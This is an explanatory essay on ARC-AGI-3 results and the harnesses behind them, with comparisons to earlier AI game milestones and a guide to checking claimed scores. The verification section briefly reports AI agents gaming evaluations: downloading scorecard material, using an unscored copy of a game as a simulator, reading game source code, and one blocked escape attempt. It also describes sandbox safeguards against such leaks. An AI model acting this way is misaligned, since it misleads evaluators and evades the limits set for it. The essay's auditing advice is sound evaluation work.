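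Sol reasoned less before each move when its earlier reasoning was available, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. It also learned more during play and followed more coherent strategies. Compaction then raised the score further and saved more tokens. OpenAI gives a figure only for the two settings together, so the 25-point gain can't be divided between them.

OpenAI ran this test itself and has an interest in the result. But the settings are general and give the model no information about the games, so the test is good evidence that the official score understated what Sol could do. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. By that estimate, the two settings raised Sol's score from about a quarter of the human average to about four fifths.

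The test doesn't show that Sol is better than Claude Opus 5, although The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. Sol earned its score on the public games with OpenAI's harness at maximum reasoning effort. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on the semi-private games with its own harness, and only at high effort because it had little time. The article also compares the 38.3% with Sol's official 7.8%, which makes the gain look almost fivefold, but the 7.8% is a semi-private score too. The right starting point is 13.3%, which means the score almost tripled.

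### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

ARC Prize's tests of Astra avoid these problems, because ARC Prize ran both harnesses itself on the same held-out games. It also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies. ARC Prize reports these scores and costs for the semi-private set (costs rounded to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
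|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the Provider Adapter, how much Astra thinks before each move hardly affects its score. The six scores are within about three points of each other, and each comes from a single run, so their ranking is unreliable. With the Standard harness, the scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, probably because a model that loses its reasoning after every move can partly compensate by working everything out again, which it does better with more effort. The gap between the harnesses is 80 points at low effort and 36 at maximum.

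One odd result in the table is that, with the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Without private reasoning, the model may reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it does a little reasoning in private, which the harness discards. This would fit ARC Prize's observation earlier in the year that GPT models tended to reply with only the name of an action. ARC Prize doesn't discuss the anomaly, though, and with one run per setting it could be partly chance.

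Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points to the last row of the table, where Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort. That is 34 points more than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Astra could presumably still think in its visible replies, but the result suggests that retained reasoning doesn't explain the whole gain. If the model produced little or no private reasoning in that run, there was little to retain, and most of the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must have come from how the adapter handles the history.

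The 99.9% run also cost 28% less than the best Standard run. Across the public and semi-private games, Astra succeeded with both harnesses in 167 of the 480 possible combinations of game and reasoning effort. In those 167, ARC Prize found that the adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens. These were presumably the easier combinations, so the savings on harder games may be different.

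Even the cheaper runs cost more than paying people to play. The best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

All twelve runs also exceeded the $10,000 limit that ARC Prize's testing policy sets for a semi-private run. When Claude Opus 4.8 went over that limit in June, ARC Prize announced that it would start enforcing a maximum cost per game. If such limits cut short any games by the models it tested between then and September, part of Astra's lead over those models is due to a bigger budget.

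### How much is the model and how much the harness?

The comparison that spread at Astra's launch was between its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and The Next Web published the comparison with Sol. Constantin, who writes for The Next Web, later pointed out that Astra's score comes from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, so the gap reflects both a new model and a new way of testing.

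The available scores allow a rough separation of the two:

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning retained, history compacted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% semi-private, 13.3% public | 38.3% public (OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% semi-private | 98.6% semi-private |

Better memory added 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra. Switching from Sol to Astra added 55 points with the Standard harness and about 60 with the better memory, though the second comparison mixes public and semi-private games. So the change of model made the bigger difference, and Astra with the worse memory scored well above Sol with the better one. Constantin goes too far when she credits the harness and "not the model" in her headline, but she is right that the 99.9% score isn't a property of the model alone.

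The harness's effect on the score depends on the model, because a good memory helps more when the model has worked out something useful to store. It also depends on how far the score can still rise, and Astra could have gained at most 37 points however good the adapter was. These figures therefore don't give the harness a fixed share of the score.

Software matters in the offline competition too, where entrants can't use a provider's memory features and have to build their own. Banwait and Frieder started from the same Qwen model, and some of the large gap between their scores comes from changes to the model. Frieder describes removing parts of the network and compressing the rest to fit the contest's hardware, then training it further to repair the damage. After six hours of play, one submission switched to weights improved by reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.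 But much of the work went into the surrounding software. The system keeps each session's state in memory while the agent runs a tool, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the same text, and a small helper model speeds up text generation. In a nine-hour contest, a faster agent can do more reasoning and make more moves. Frieder credits the result to many such choices combined, not to any single one.

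### Scores up to December 2026

Several models have since scored close to 100%, and the gap between the harnesses has remained. ARC Prize lists one ARC-AGI-3 score for each model and doesn't state the harness in that list. Faisal reports separate scores for some of the models in his account of the results of 4 December. Together they give this picture:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
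|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) | 17 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% | 30 points |

ARC Prize's list gives 97.72% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. This is probably the adapter score, because the list gives the adapter score for the other three models, and 97.72% can't be Fable's Standard score if Faisal's figure of 81.2% is right. The list also includes three more models, with 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 96.37% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 72.44% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but nothing shows which harness ARC Prize used for them.

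The unlabelled list can mislead readers in the same way as the press comparisons. In it, Anthropic's models gain nearly 68 points, from 30.16% for Opus 5 in July to 97.72% for Fable 5.2 in November. On the Standard harness alone, they gain 51 points, which is still a very large improvement in less than four months, and none of it comes from the Provider Adapter.

The choice of harness also changes which model comes first. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, while Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points with the Standard harness. The leading models' adapter scores are now so close to the maximum that they barely differ, while the Standard scores in the table span 31 points.

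It isn't clear why Fable 5.2 loses so much less than the others. It may write better notes, or the Standard harness may handle the companies' models slightly differently, which is one of the points in dispute.

### Which harness is fair?

At launch, ARC Prize tested models only through their providers' interfaces, with the same prompt for all of them and no custom software, or "harness". The Decoder reported that ARC Prize wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the people who build systems around it. Some software was still needed to pass on the frames and control what was kept. ARC Prize kept the visible notes and dropped the private reasoning, which affected the scores.

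The main argument for a common minimal interface is that it lets people compare models. If every company uses its own memory features, one model may beat another because its provider's software writes better summaries. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to win these games using only its own notes. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

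OpenAI objects that nobody uses its models without their earlier reasoning. It says it trains the models with that reasoning in view and deploys them the same way in its products, so a test that removes the reasoning measures how a model performs under conditions it wasn't trained for. OpenAI adds that this wasn't the first surprisingly low score on a public benchmark caused by a generic harness that dropped the reasoning.

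A common interface can also favour some models over others. One that drops private reasoning favours models that usually write out their reasoning in their replies, which is why ARC Prize changed its prompt in June. According to The Decoder, the dispute in July was over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface for OpenAI's models that lacked features Anthropic's interface offered. If so, the two companies' models weren't tested under equal conditions.

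The comparison with people also supports OpenAI's side. In its testing policy, ARC Prize says it tries to give every test-taker, human or AI, the same procedure. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they remembered what they had just been thinking. A person who forgot every thought after each key press, and had only brief notes, would surely do worse than the human baseline. Note-taking is also not one of the four abilities that ARC Prize says the games test, which are exploring, modelling the game, setting goals, and planning and carrying out the plan. The adapter score is therefore better evidence of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. The Standard score is more useful for ranking models from different companies, as long as readers don't give small differences much weight.

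ARC Prize has moved some way towards this view. It first responded to OpenAI's test by defending its standardized approach. According to an update to The Decoder's article, François Chollet then said that harnesses are not allowed if they are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. General settings are acceptable if they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but thought it tolerable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The Decoder took this as an admission that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. But Chollet also said that ARC Prize had discussed with OpenAI at length how to test its models, particularly with regard to compaction, and that the company was only now "starting to figure out the answer".

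In September ARC Prize turned this position into a rule, and its policy now states that the two harnesses answer different questions.

Chollet's conditions clearly allow retained reasoning and compaction, and clearly exclude a harness with features fitted to ARC-AGI-3, such as Schema. General coding agents are harder to classify. Claude Code seems to meet both conditions, because Anthropic didn't develop it for these games and any customer can use it. But it also lets the model run programs and keep files, which nearly tripled Claude Fable 5's score on the public games. ARC Prize keeps code execution off by default and promises to declare any exception, so neither of its two harnesses measures what a model can do with the tools that programmers give it every day.

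## What decided earlier claims of beating a game?

People argued about what a game score means well before ARC-AGI-3. AI systems had already beaten Montezuma's Revenge, Dota 2 and Pokémon in some sense, and later tests under different conditions clarified what those wins meant. NetHack poses a different problem because its published scores come from unfinished games.

### Montezuma's Revenge and sticky actions

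Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Earning points can take hundreds of precise moves, so a program that learns from rewards gets very little feedback. The best earlier programs of this kind averaged about 11,500 points. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reported an average of 43,763, compared with 34,900 for human experts. A version that used some knowledge of the game averaged 666,474, and its best run passed 18 million, roughly ten times the human world record.

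Go-Explore starts by building an archive of situations it has reached. It shrinks each frame to a blurry grey picture of 11 by 8 cells and treats frames that then look identical as the same situation. It repeats four steps:

1. Pick a situation from the archive.
2. Go back to exactly that situation.
3. Press buttons at random for up to 100 frames.
4. Store any new situation, or any better route to an old one.

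This phase uses no neural network. It depends on step 2, which is easy because the researchers could save and restore the state of the emulator, the program that imitates an Atari console. They could also have replayed the moves, since the emulator is deterministic, but restoring a saved state took at most a tenth as many simulated steps.

The result is a list of moves that earns a high score as long as nothing in the game changes. It is no better evidence of skill than the program that replays human moves on ARC-AGI-3.

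*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) had already introduced sticky actions, which can expose such lists. With a fixed probability, usually 25%, the game ignores the player's new action and repeats the previous one. Unlike a player who watches the screen, a memorised list of moves can't correct for a late jump. If the list changes buttons 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

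According to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), sticky actions badly hurt a program that exploits determinism but don't hurt more robust learners. But *Dopamine* (2018) found that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of two ordinary learning programs too, though the better program stayed ahead. A drop under sticky actions therefore doesn't prove memorisation unless it is very large.

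In their first announcement, the Go-Explore researchers used a weaker test, a random wait of up to 30 moves at the start of the game. A single fixed list of moves fails this test, but everything after the wait is still predictable. For the paper, they used both the random wait and sticky actions, and trained a neural network to reproduce the routes from the archive under these conditions. The network started near the end of a route, practised until it did at least as well as the original, and then started a little earlier. When the network had one route to learn from, 40% of attempts succeeded, and when it had ten, all five attempts succeeded.

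The average of 43,763 comes from these networks, which won the first level in 99.8% of the randomised tests, so they could play the game and were not just repeating memorised moves.

However, randomness affected only the second phase and the test. Most rival programs faced it throughout training, so the comparison with 11,500 points is between methods that worked under different rules. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that their rules suit many real problems, since engineers often train robots in a simulator they can control. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but the comparison is still unequal. In 2021 the group published a version that learned to return to earlier situations by playing, so it could also train with randomness.

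The knowledge supplied by hand made an even bigger difference, raising the average fifteenfold. The researchers wrote detectors that used the picture to identify the character's position, the room, the level and the keys held. The first phase used these facts to decide which situations counted as different. The final network saw only the screen, but it learned from much better routes.

The score could also mislead. In 51 of the 57 first-phase runs that won level 1 without this extra knowledge, the highest-scoring route exploited a bug that keeps the player in a treasure room where valuable gems keep appearing. The researchers removed those routes before training the networks. Leaving them in would have raised the score but made it a worse measure of how well the program played.

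### OpenAI Five and its 17 heroes

In Dota 2, two teams of five players, each controlling a hero with its own abilities, try to destroy each other's base. On 13 April 2019, the AI system OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It had learned by playing against itself for the equivalent of about 45,000 years.

The teams chose from 17 heroes, though the full game had 117 at the time. OpenAI had also removed some items that let a player control several units at once. Seventeen heroes can form 6,188 different teams of five, while 117 can form about 168 million. The victory is therefore good evidence about only a small part of Dota 2. OG played under the same restrictions, but its players had spent their careers on the full game, while the network had trained on the reduced one.

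*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists two tests against people, the OG match and the OpenAI Arena. In the Arena, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games. It lost 42 games to 29 teams, so at least one team beat it more than once.

Those repeat wins, though few, suggest that some teams had found a weakness in OpenAI Five. If it lost about one game in 170 purely through bad luck, a team would rarely beat it twice without playing hundreds of games. A team that had found a weakness could use it again, because the network didn't learn from the public games. OpenAI had seen this in 2017 with an earlier system for one-against-one matches. That system beat top professionals, but other players then found they could win by leading its computer-controlled soldiers on a long chase, which it hadn't encountered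 in training.

Thousands of games against weaker but more varied opponents could reveal such weaknesses, while two games against the best team in the world couldn't. The 99.4% win rate is still a very strong result, though even those thousands of games covered only the 17 heroes.

### Pokémon with and without help

Pokémon Red and Blue are nearly identical role-playing games from the 1990s. The player explores a region, wins eight badges and beats a final series of opponents. In early 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet became known for playing Red in a public livestream, but it needed about 35,000 actions to win three badges.

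Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Blue on 2 May 2025, after 813 hours and about 106,500 actions. The independent developer Joel Zhang ran the attempt, and he was still building the harness as the model played. On Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025), the project's information page, he describes what it supplied:

- a screenshot with a grid drawn over it, and facts such as the player's position, which the software read directly from the game's memory
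- a map in text form that filled in as the model explored
- separate copies of Gemini for finding routes and for solving the boulder puzzles in Victory Road, the last dungeon
- another copy that criticised the play every 25 turns and suggested what to do next, using what Gemini remembered about the game.

Zhang says he gave the model no walkthroughs and only one specific hint, that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. He also changed the harness to improve the model's general decisions. Even apart from that hint, a person noticed where the model was failing and changed the software to help.

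*DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) quotes Google's finding that Gemini played "roughly as well" without the image of the game. The first completion is therefore evidence that Gemini could plan and act on a prepared description of the game, but much weaker evidence that it could navigate by sight.

Zhang then froze the harness and started again. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, calls this second run fully autonomous and says it took 406.5 hours and 36,801 actions, half the time and about a third of the actions of the first run. The second run is better evidence because nobody repaired the software during it. But it used a newer version of Gemini, so the two runs don't show how much of the gain came from the finished harness.

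OpenAI's models were faster still by their reported step counts. According to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*, o3 finished Red in 18,184 steps and GPT-5 in 6,470. GPT-5's count is not directly comparable with that of Gemini's second run, which was almost six times as high, because a step can contain one button press or many, depending on the harness, and the games and aids also differed.

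Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, concluded that these differences "made meaningful comparison impossible". They ran five models with the same harness on Pokémon Emerald, a later game, up to the first badge. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, while an average human player took 1 hour 22 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes, so a single run is weak evidence of its usual speed. In their 2025 competition, no leading model made real progress in the game without an elaborate harness.

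#### Thinner harnesses

Claude took another year to finish Red, as *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* recounts. Claude Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building, mainly because it kept ignoring a key card on the floor. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps but stayed there for months because it failed to recognise the floor switches that open the way. Opus 4.7 recognised them and won in May 2026.

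The harness had changed again by then. The developer had added tools for zooming in on the screen and storing screenshots, and had removed some visual hints and a second copy of Claude that criticised the first. The post argues that the new tools weren't decisive, since Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming in. That is plausible, but nobody had run Opus 4.6 with the new harness to check. Opus 4.7 could also queue more button presses in a step, so a lower step count doesn't show that it played more efficiently.

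Gemini had meanwhile finished the game with less and less help. About two months before Claude's win, it finished without the text map, the ready-made helpers for routes and boulders, or the data on which squares it could walk on, though it could still write its own programs to find routes. This answers much of the criticism of its first win, because a newer model didn't need the elaborate harness.

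In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported that Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from screenshots alone. The model had no map, no navigation aids and no data from the game's memory. Anthropic didn't publish the harness, the number of steps or the number of attempts.

In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Qingze Hu describes trying to reproduce the result. His harness gave Fable 5 one screenshot per turn and the model's own notes, and let it press buttons. Every 20 turns, the model replaced its history with a summary. It won the first of the eight badges after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. That supports Anthropic's claim about the harness, though Hu made only one run and covered only the start of the game.

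#### Games the model has read about

Hu's logs show a different problem. On turn 78, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop, but the item didn't appear in the game's text until turn 219. The model also used the English names of towns and characters, although the screen text was in Chinese. Hu had told it not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, but the instruction couldn't remove that knowledge from the model.

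The model therefore still knew something about the map after the map was removed from the harness. Guides to the early Pokémon games are widely available online, and Claude and Gemini models have both used remembered facts in other runs. An ARC-AGI-3 game avoids this problem when it is new and unpublished.

Hu then gave the same model and harness a fan-made game, Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, which appeared in January 2026 and for which the model had probably seen no guides. *The Brave Wanderer* compares the two runs:

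| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Time a person would need to get as far | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Uses of the word "blocked" by the model | 264 | 905 |

In the unfamiliar game, Fable 5 learned the menus, caught creatures and won a rematch after writing down a plan. But it walked past a healing centre and, when it later received a task there, couldn't work out where the centre was. It could evidently learn rules and follow a story, but it was bad at building a map from what it saw.

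The comparison probably overstates the value of remembered guides. Hu points out that the new game starts in a harder maze, and he has only one run of each game. In another test, Fable 5 failed three times to cross an early route in Pokémon Crystal, although Crystal is also an old game with plenty of guides. Hu thinks the model remembers Crystal less precisely. Alternatively, some maps may be harder to read from the screen. As a cleaner test, Hu proposes rearranging FireRed's map and leaving the rest of the game unchanged.

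By the summer of 2026, models from all three companies had finished a main Pokémon game, and Anthropic reported a win with almost no help from the harness. People had earlier doubted how much of the progress was due to the software, but the remaining doubt was whether the model relied on what it remembered about the game. A win with a thin harness can show that the model didn't need a navigation tool, but testing whether it needed a guide requires a game it doesn't already know.

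### NetHack as a percentage

NetHack is a dungeon game with simple text graphics. To win, a player must descend through more than 50 levels, which can take tens of thousands of actions. The game generates a new dungeon each time, and death ends the attempt. Few attempts end in a win, so researchers need a way to measure the others.

The game's own score is a poor guide because, as *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) points out, an expert can win while deliberately keeping it low. BALROG, a set of games for testing language models, uses records of human play instead. It measures an agent's progress by the deepest dungeon level it reached and its highest experience level, a measure of its character's strength. The agent's score is based on how often human runs that got that far went on to win. For instance, if a fifth of the people who reached a certain depth eventually won, an agent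 that reached it might score 20%.

When *BALROG* (2024) came out, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57%. The best attempt by any model reached only the third level of the dungeon.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reported much higher scores for coding agents with a searchable log of the game, as in the Duke harness for ARC-AGI-3. The best single attempt scored 25.7%, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published attempt. When an agent played five attempts in a row and kept its log between them, the best result was 40.8%.

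The scale behind the 25.7% score measures chances of winning, so a few levels can add very little to the score in one part of the dungeon and a lot in another. The score therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the game was completed, though Epoch AI's description of it as based on dungeon levels 1 to 50 and experience levels 1 to 30 could suggest that.

The people in the records may have had about one chance in four of winning, but a score of 25.7% doesn't mean the agent did. A person who gets deep into the dungeon has usually collected good equipment and learned how to survive there, whereas an agent could get the same credit for depth by running down the stairs until something killed it. The agent would also earn nothing directly for a sensible trip back up, or for exploring a side branch that made a later win more likely.

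The rise from 1.57% to 25.7% is also hard to interpret. It compares an average over several attempts with a single best attempt. In BALROG's standard test, a model sees only the last 16 observations and has no tools, whereas the newer agents had tools and the full log. Agents have clearly improved a great deal since they were reaching only the third level of the dungeon, but these figures don't show by how much, or how much of the improvement came from better models.

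The 40.8% requires even more care because Fox and colleagues kept the dungeon the same across the five attempts, so an agent that had died could look up where the stairs and dangers were. This is a fair test of whether an agent learns from its failures, which was their purpose. But it is closer to Bedi's warm runs on ARC-AGI-3 than to ordinary NetHack, where each game has a new dungeon.

The same log-keeping method scored 97.4% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Claude Fable 5, counting the better of two runs. RHAE doesn't measure a chance of winning, so this score doesn't show that the method is about four times better at ARC-AGI-3 than at NetHack.

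In all four games, the reported results could be accurate and still mean less than "AI beats the game" suggests. Headlines usually leave out the conditions that limited these results: saved states in Montezuma's Revenge, a 17-hero limit in Dota 2, maps and remembered guides in Pokémon, and a scale built from human games in NetHack. More play under the same conditions would have done little to show how much they mattered. Observers learned more from sticky actions and an unfamiliar Pokémon game because these removed something the player might have been relying on.

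## How can a claimed result be checked?

When an agent is reported to have scored 100%, an outsider usually has an announcement, a link to a scorecard and perhaps some code. The easiest checks use what is already public. Running the agent again takes more resources and is ideally done on games that neither it nor its makers have seen.

### The scorecard

A developer's software opens a scorecard on ARC Prize's server, sends moves to the games and then closes the scorecard. The server runs the games, counts the actions and calculates the score. A scorecard therefore rules out an invented number, a wrong formula or a mistake about whether the agent won. *Tycho* reports that the evaluation program for another ARC-AGI-3 agent, AERA, recorded a game as solved whether the agent won, lost or got no response from the game.

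Developers who want a place on the community leaderboard must use the server's Competition Mode. In this mode, ARC Prize gives the agent a single session with each game. The agent can restart a level but not a whole game, it can't look up its score while playing, and any game it skips still counts towards the total. These rules stop a developer from playing a game several times on the server and keeping the best attempt, but anyone can still practise the public games on an ordinary computer, where they run at about 2,000 frames a second and leave no online record.

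Agno and the Tycho team both got their scorecards by replaying finished runs. Their agents played first, and the software then sent the recorded moves to the server. This can be innocent, since a scorecard stays open for at most 24 hours and a slow agent may need longer for 25 games. Replaying also doesn't change the score, because the games are deterministic. But a scorecard from a replay proves only that a sequence of actions earns a certain score. It doesn't show whether the agent found that sequence on its first attempt, on its tenth, or in someone's notes.

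SAGE, a harness running Claude Opus 4.6, has an official scorecard with a score of 94.85% and 24 of the 25 games won. On a web page also titled *ARC-AGI-3*, its makers disclose that the model had network access and that their method starts with "source analysis", which appears to mean reading the games' program code. A reader with only the scorecard could not know either fact. On the same page, they claim third place on the human leaderboard, so the server apparently can't distinguish a program's moves from a person's.

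### Replays and reasoning traces

A replay shows every frame and every move. The opening moves are the most useful to check, because a newcomer has to spend some of them finding out what the controls do. A player who tries each key, bumps into things and changes course after a surprise is probably learning, while one who heads straight for an unmarked goal on level 1 probably knew something about the game beforehand.

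Many replays fall between these two. With Claude Opus 5, Tycho used 39% as many actions as the human baselines and did at least as well as the best recorded human attempt on all 25 games. Either an outstanding learner or an agent with good notes would play like that.

The agent's reasoning can help when checking a result. A developer's software can attach an explanation to each move, but neither the server nor anyone else verifies that this reasoning led to the move. ARC Prize's own harness trims long explanations to keep the data for each move within 16 KB. The full responses stay in the tester's local files, so an outsider should ask for those.

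Reasoning traces are more useful for showing that a model had prior knowledge of a game than for ruling it out. In the Pokémon test described earlier, Claude Fable 5 named an item in its notes 141 turns before the game mentioned it, which showed that it already knew about the game. If a trace contains no such evidence, the model may still have used prior knowledge without writing it down, or mentioned it only in private reasoning that the provider doesn't release.

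### How many runs, and which one counted?

A perfect score is weaker evidence when it is the best of several attempts. How much weaker depends on whether the team reran the whole set of games or only the ones that went badly.

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of winning each game, and its results in different games are independent. Its chance of winning all 25 in one run is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. If the team makes two complete runs and reports the better one, the chance of a perfect record rises to 14%. If the team instead replays only the lost games, once each, and keeps the better results, the chance of a win in each game rises to 99%, and the chance of a perfect record to 0.99²⁵, or 78%. The team would need to report the best of about 20 complete runs to get the same chance.

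Fox and colleagues raised their public score with Claude Fable 5 from 94.6% to 97.4% by rerunning some of the games. *Tycho* notes that they released official scorecards for the first pass but not for the reruns. An outsider can therefore confirm the lower score more easily than the higher one.

Outsiders cannot inspect the runs behind some scores. Bedi gives cold scores for Gemini, Grok and GLM but does not list those runs on the leaderboard or link to their scorecards. His argument that notes help weaker models depends on these scores.

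A team can also select the best of several versions before the final run. The Tycho team set aside five randomly chosen games for developing its harness, which is good practice. But it then compared four versions of the agent on all 25 games, using Claude Opus 4.8, and used the best one for the runs that scored 100%. Choosing among four versions leaves little room for luck, and the team reported all four scores. In a later study with newer models and a revised harness, it ran each combination of model and version three times, and every combination averaged at least 98.68%, so it is unlikely that the design needs a lucky run to score close to 100%.

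### What could the agent reach?

An agent that can run code might find the game's program on the same computer, look up a solution online, or practise on a second copy of the game without using any scored actions.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) reports weaknesses of this kind in its own test. In an earlier run on the game dc22, GPT-5.5 appears to have downloaded a scorecard or related material from the internet. The harness had also allowed an agent to open a second copy of a game and use it as an unscored simulator. Neither problem could have been detected from the scores alone.

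The follow-up study, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, describes the safeguards that the developer then used:

- The agent runs in an isolated container, a sealed-off part of the computer.
- The real names of the games appear nowhere that the agent can read, and neither does the name ARC-AGI.
- Web search is off, and the agent's software can connect only to the services it needs to run.

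A capable agent might still edit its own configuration and turn web access back on. Hiding the games' names won't help if the model recognises a game from the picture, or if the person who wrote the harness has played it.

The harness in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) scored 85.1% on the public games. Its developers made 18 passes through their logs to look for leaks. They found no internet traffic, no reading of game code and no real game names in 13,335 logs. They did find one escape attempt, which a guard blocked. A claim of autonomous play needs this kind of evidence, although here the developers audited their own system.

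Notes can also carry knowledge from one run to the next, so a reader needs to know what was in the agent's files when it started each game. Tycho gives each run a separate workspace, while Agno's warm runs deliberately start with the earlier manuals.

People may also have intervened during a run. A developer can change a prompt, restart a stuck agent or repair the harness partway through, as Joel Zhang did during Gemini's first completed Pokémon game. Dated versions of the code help show whether the design stayed fixed, but people can still learn from one run and improve the software for the next. *Tycho* openly describes this process, in which people chose design changes between runs and then froze the harness. This is ordinary engineering, but it can also build knowledge of 25 public games into the design.

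### Code, reruns and new games

Reading the code can uncover stored solutions, hints about particular games, and instructions that treat one game differently from the others. It can't show what the model learned in training or whether the published code produced the score.

An independent rerun removes much of that doubt by showing that the published system works without its makers and that the score wasn't just a lucky run. Cost used to be a serious obstacle. Tycho's July run with Claude Opus 5 cost an estimated $2,986, but less than four months later the team reached 100% with GPT-6.2 Sol for about $31, so an outsider can now afford several reruns. But a rerun on the same games wouldn't reveal overfitting. ARC Prize's program that replays human moves, for example, would pass every time.

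Only new games can test for that, and outsiders don't have access to the hidden ones. *Continual-ARC* (2026) describes a substitute. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 28 new games on ARC Prize's engine, with rules meant to differ from those of the public games. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro at first did worse on the new games than on the public ones. The researchers made eight games easier and selected 25 of the 28, after which Kimi won 28% of the levels in each set. GLM-5.3 Flash, which was not used in the selection, won 43% of the new levels and 40% of the public ones.

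GLM's result is mildly reassuring, since a model that relied on knowledge of the public games should have done better on those. Kimi's equal scores are not reassuring, because the researchers adjusted the new games to produce them. If Kimi had an unfair advantage on the public games, the adjustment would have made the new games too easy and hidden that advantage. No person has played the new games, so there is no human baseline for judging efficiency. Still, if an agent won all the public games but failed most of the new ones, its makers would need to explain the gap.

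### ARC Prize's three routes

ARC Prize accepts results by three routes, which involve very different amounts of checking.

Anyone can submit a result through the community route. In its instructions for submitters, ARC Prize asks for a general-purpose method, public code that reproduces the results, and a new idea. It excludes lookup tables and answer keys taken from human play. For ARC-AGI-3, it requires a scorecard and takes the score from it. In the same instructions, ARC Prize calls self-reported scores "untrustworthy by design" and promises not to display them, but the community leaderboard now shows them along with their costs. The leaderboard also includes ARC Prize's own "Human Intelligence Harness", which seems to be the kind of answer key that the rules exclude and is presumably there as a demonstration.

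ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes the verified route, which uses the semi-private games. The foundation chooses which commercial models to test. Their providers must earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with so many customers has good reason to make its models useful beyond one benchmark. That may be true, but such a company can also afford to train its models on thousands of similar games.

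Developers of a harness can't require ARC Prize to test it, but ARC Prize may select an exceptional open-source entry from the community leaderboard after consulting its academic panel. It then audits the code and runs the entry itself, in under 12 hours and for at most $10,000. It reimburses up to $2,500 of a developer's costs for a new high score. On the November copy of the community leaderboard, no entry for ARC-AGI-3, the current benchmark, had a verified score.

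ARC Prize accepts a submission's score only if its public and semi-private scores are within 15 points of each other. For a claim of 100%, this sensibly requires at least 85% on the unseen semi-private games, but the rule works less well at lower scores. An agent that scored 14% on the public games and 0% on the semi-private ones would pass, while one that scored 60% on the public games and 80% on the semi-private ones would fail, even though ARC Prize expects semi-private scores to be higher.

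To protect the games, ARC Prize requires every provider to agree to retain no data, and it keeps web search off during tests. Outsiders can't check whether providers comply. ARC Prize also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores and treats a shrinking gap as a possible sign of a leak. That makes sense for ARC-AGI-1, where the public puzzles are easier and a leak would raise the semi-private score towards the public one. In ARC-AGI-3, the semi-private score is expected to be higher, so a leak would widen the gap. The comparison is also of little use once a model scores nearly 100% on both sets, because the gap is then close to zero.

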